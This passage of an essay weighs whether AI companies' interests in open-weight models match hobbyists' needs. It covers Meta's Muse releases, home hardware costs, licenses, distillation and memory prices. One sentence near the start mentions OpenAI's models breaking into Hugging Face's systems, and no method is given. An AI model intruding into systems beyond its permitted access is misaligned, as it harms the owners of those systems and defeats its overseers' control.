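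Artzi says open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while academics, Artzi included, need them for research. Artzi is also skeptical of Hugging Face. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company asked OpenAI for what looked like a $100 million gift to its platform. In Artzi's view, a company acting in the spirit of open source would not have tied the money to its own site.

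Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. The essay deliberately leaves out Google, according to the footnote that discloses this job. The omission is large because Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, publishes small models and sells access to its best ones.

Artzi's point about money matters more to hobbyists than the list of motives does. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but training a large model also takes expensive hardware and electricity. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably pays for some of the open models, and that closed companies have also paid for part of them, if the accusations of distillation are true. Hobbyists can improve a model once they have it, but they depend on a company or government having a reason to pay for the next one.

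### Meta closes its models, then opens some

Meta's decisions in 2026 are the best test, because it had published its main models for years and then began to sell access.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, but five days later Meta promised to publish the weights |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open, under the permissive Apache license |
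| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open, with limits on commercial use |

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed launch in April a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta's newest models were therefore closed when it signed the July letter.

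In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favor of American open-source AI, and Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. The model was then Meta's most advanced on the market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*. Nolan suggests Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of its rivals', and to have a political argument for government support. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the move as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not control.

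Nine weeks later, Meta published what seem to be the promised weights as Muse Spark Open. By then it had launched two newer and better generations. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Its most capable models, described in *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026), are available only through its API and its coding product.

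In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The security concern may be sincere, but a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same choice.

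The pattern also fits Habibi's finding about leads. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but the model still trailed the best Chinese ones. Customers who wanted a stronger open model could already download one, so Meta gave up less by publishing Muse Spark Open than it would have by publishing Muse Wonder.

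### A home computer with a terabyte of memory

Meta presented the October release partly as a benefit to people at home. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) defends "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Its example of a home setup is two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each.

This would work, but it would be expensive for a hobby. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 816 GB, so it needs both machines. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and reading those 42 GB at 1.2 TB per second limits the pair to about 29 tokens per second if the machines work in turn. Apple charged about $9,500 for a 512 GB Mac Studio in 2025, so two would have cost about $19,000.

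*Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five companies that hosted the model the day after its release, all at $4.25 per million output tokens. At that price, $19,000 would buy a hobbyist about 4.5 billion tokens, and the two Macs would have to run nonstop for almost five years to produce that many. The hosts also charge for input tokens, so a heavy user would break even sooner. Someone with confidential documents might buy the Macs anyway, but most hobbyists who want this model will use a host.

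Competition had not yet led any host to charge less than the others. It may do so later, and being able to switch still protects customers if one host raises its price or withdraws the model.

### What other companies kept closed

Alibaba publishes small Qwen models but sells some of its larger ones only through its API. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a blog post by Martin Alderson, says this practice has become more common and that Mistral and Moonshot have added restrictive license conditions. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which keep down the price of branded drugs. The post predates Meta's return to open weights, so it makes the trend look more uniform than it was by October.

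Mistral has switched between closed and open releases. It kept its Medium 3 model closed in May 2025, then published the much larger Mistral Large 3 under the Apache license that December. Lambert wrote that by October 17, 2026, Mistral had announced Large 4 but not released its weights. Four days later, Kitson reported that Mistral had released the model, but didn't say whether the release included the weights.

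Restrictive licenses usually matter less to hobbyists than closed models do. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, for example, required only products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The limits on Muse Spark Open also concern commercial use. A hobbyist who starts selling fine-tuned models would have to read these terms more carefully, as would a startup.

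OpenAI sells access to its best models but has published the weights of others, including gpt-oss-20b, which can run in 16 GB of memory. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the company had signed the July letter by the next day. Forlini suggests that OpenAI worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer, after it had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol. This would explain why a company with closed models opposed limits on open ones.

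OpenAI's position on distillation is harder to reconcile with hobbyists' interests. The letter defends the technique, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The letter and the terms are formally consistent, because the letter also objects to unlawful copying of closed models. Still, a hobbyist who wants a small model trained on the best available answers would be better off without the restriction.

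### Small models, where firms have been most reliable

Muse Glimmer is much closer to what hobbyists need than Muse Spark Open. At 4 bits, its weights take about 16 GB, so it fits comfortably on a 32 GB card and, with shorter texts, on a 24 GB one. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for privacy, lower costs or "just hacking around".

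Meta also published the model in llama.cpp's format, on a page called *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, so hobbyists did not have to wait for a volunteer to convert it. The independent developer Willison welcomed the model in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) and called its license an improvement on the "janky" Llama licenses.

Hobbyists also had other models to choose from. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares Meta's Glimmer with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4, both of which can handle texts twice as long. If any one of the three companies stopped publishing small models, hobbyists could switch to the others' models.

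Small models are a weak test of commitment, though, because companies have lost little money by giving them away. A company can train one on the outputs of a large model it already owns, and customers with difficult work still pay for the large one. The paperwork exemption for open-source models in Europe's AI Act is another incentive to release them. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. Glimmer probably qualifies, but Muse Spark Open probably does not, because European guidelines do not treat a license with commercial restrictions as open source.

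Chipmakers have a further reason to support small models. Nvidia promoted Glimmer as a model for its desktop and workstation products. The model is free and useful to hobbyists, and Nvidia makes a sale when one of them buys a better card to run it.

Giving away small models may become more expensive as they improve. If a model on a gaming graphics card can handle most everyday questions, fewer people need a subscription. Meta and Google could bear that loss more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because they also earn money from advertising. If a company kept publishing good small models after they began to replace its own paid service, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared interest than anything firms have done so far.

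### Memory and graphics cards

Demand from data centers has made memory scarce and home computers more expensive, according to the market research company IDC. The shortage could offset some of the benefit hobbyists get from better small models.

Memory manufacturers prefer to sell to data centers because those customers buy more and pay more. The fast memory in AI chips also uses more factory capacity. Micron has said this memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary computer memory to store the same amount of data. In December 2025, the company announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply its larger customers in faster-growing markets.

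Nvidia's choices are a more direct source of conflict. Its RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design, has 96 GB but sells for several times the 5090's list price. Data-center chips have even more memory. A hobbyist with 96 GB could run models about three times as large as the 5090 can hold, so Nvidia's product and pricing decisions partly determine what people can run at home.

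Nvidia has reasons for this that have nothing to do with hobbyists. Most games do not need 96 GB, and extra memory would make every gaming card more expensive. A cheap card with that much memory would also tempt businesses to buy it instead of a professional one. The license for Nvidia's gaming drivers already restricts their use in data centers. The company has defended this restriction by saying it did not design gaming cards to run around the clock there.

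Nvidia also has a strong financial reason to supply data centers first when memory is scarce. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it took in about $115 billion from data centers and about $11 billion from gaming.

A ban on open-weight models would not solve this problem, because closed models need chips and memory too. Hobbyists would gain more from competition among hardware makers. Apple's machines already offer more memory for local AI than gaming cards do, though at a high price. Even if Nvidia always supported open weights, it would still have an interest in charging hobbyists as much as it can for the memory to run them.

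### Where interests match and differ

| Issue | What firms have done or asked for | What hobbyists need | How the interests compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | Meta, Google and Alibaba publish them | Good models that fit on one machine | Match, at least while free models cost the firms few sales |
| Frontier-scale release | Signatories oppose restrictions, but several keep their best models closed | Mostly indirect benefits, such as better small models | Unknown, because nobody has measured how much large releases improve small models |
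| Licenses | Some permissive licenses, some limits on commercial use | Permission to modify and share models | Match for most unpaid use; may differ once a hobbyist sells something |
| Liability | Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect open-source developers when others misuse their work | Similar protection when they publish modified models | Match for people who publish; unknown for hobbyists as possible victims of misuse |
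| Distillation | The July letter defends it, but OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs for competing models | Small models trained on the best available answers | Match with the letter; differ from OpenAI's terms |
| Hardware prices | Chip and memory makers favor data centers, which spend more | Affordable machines with a lot of memory | Differ |
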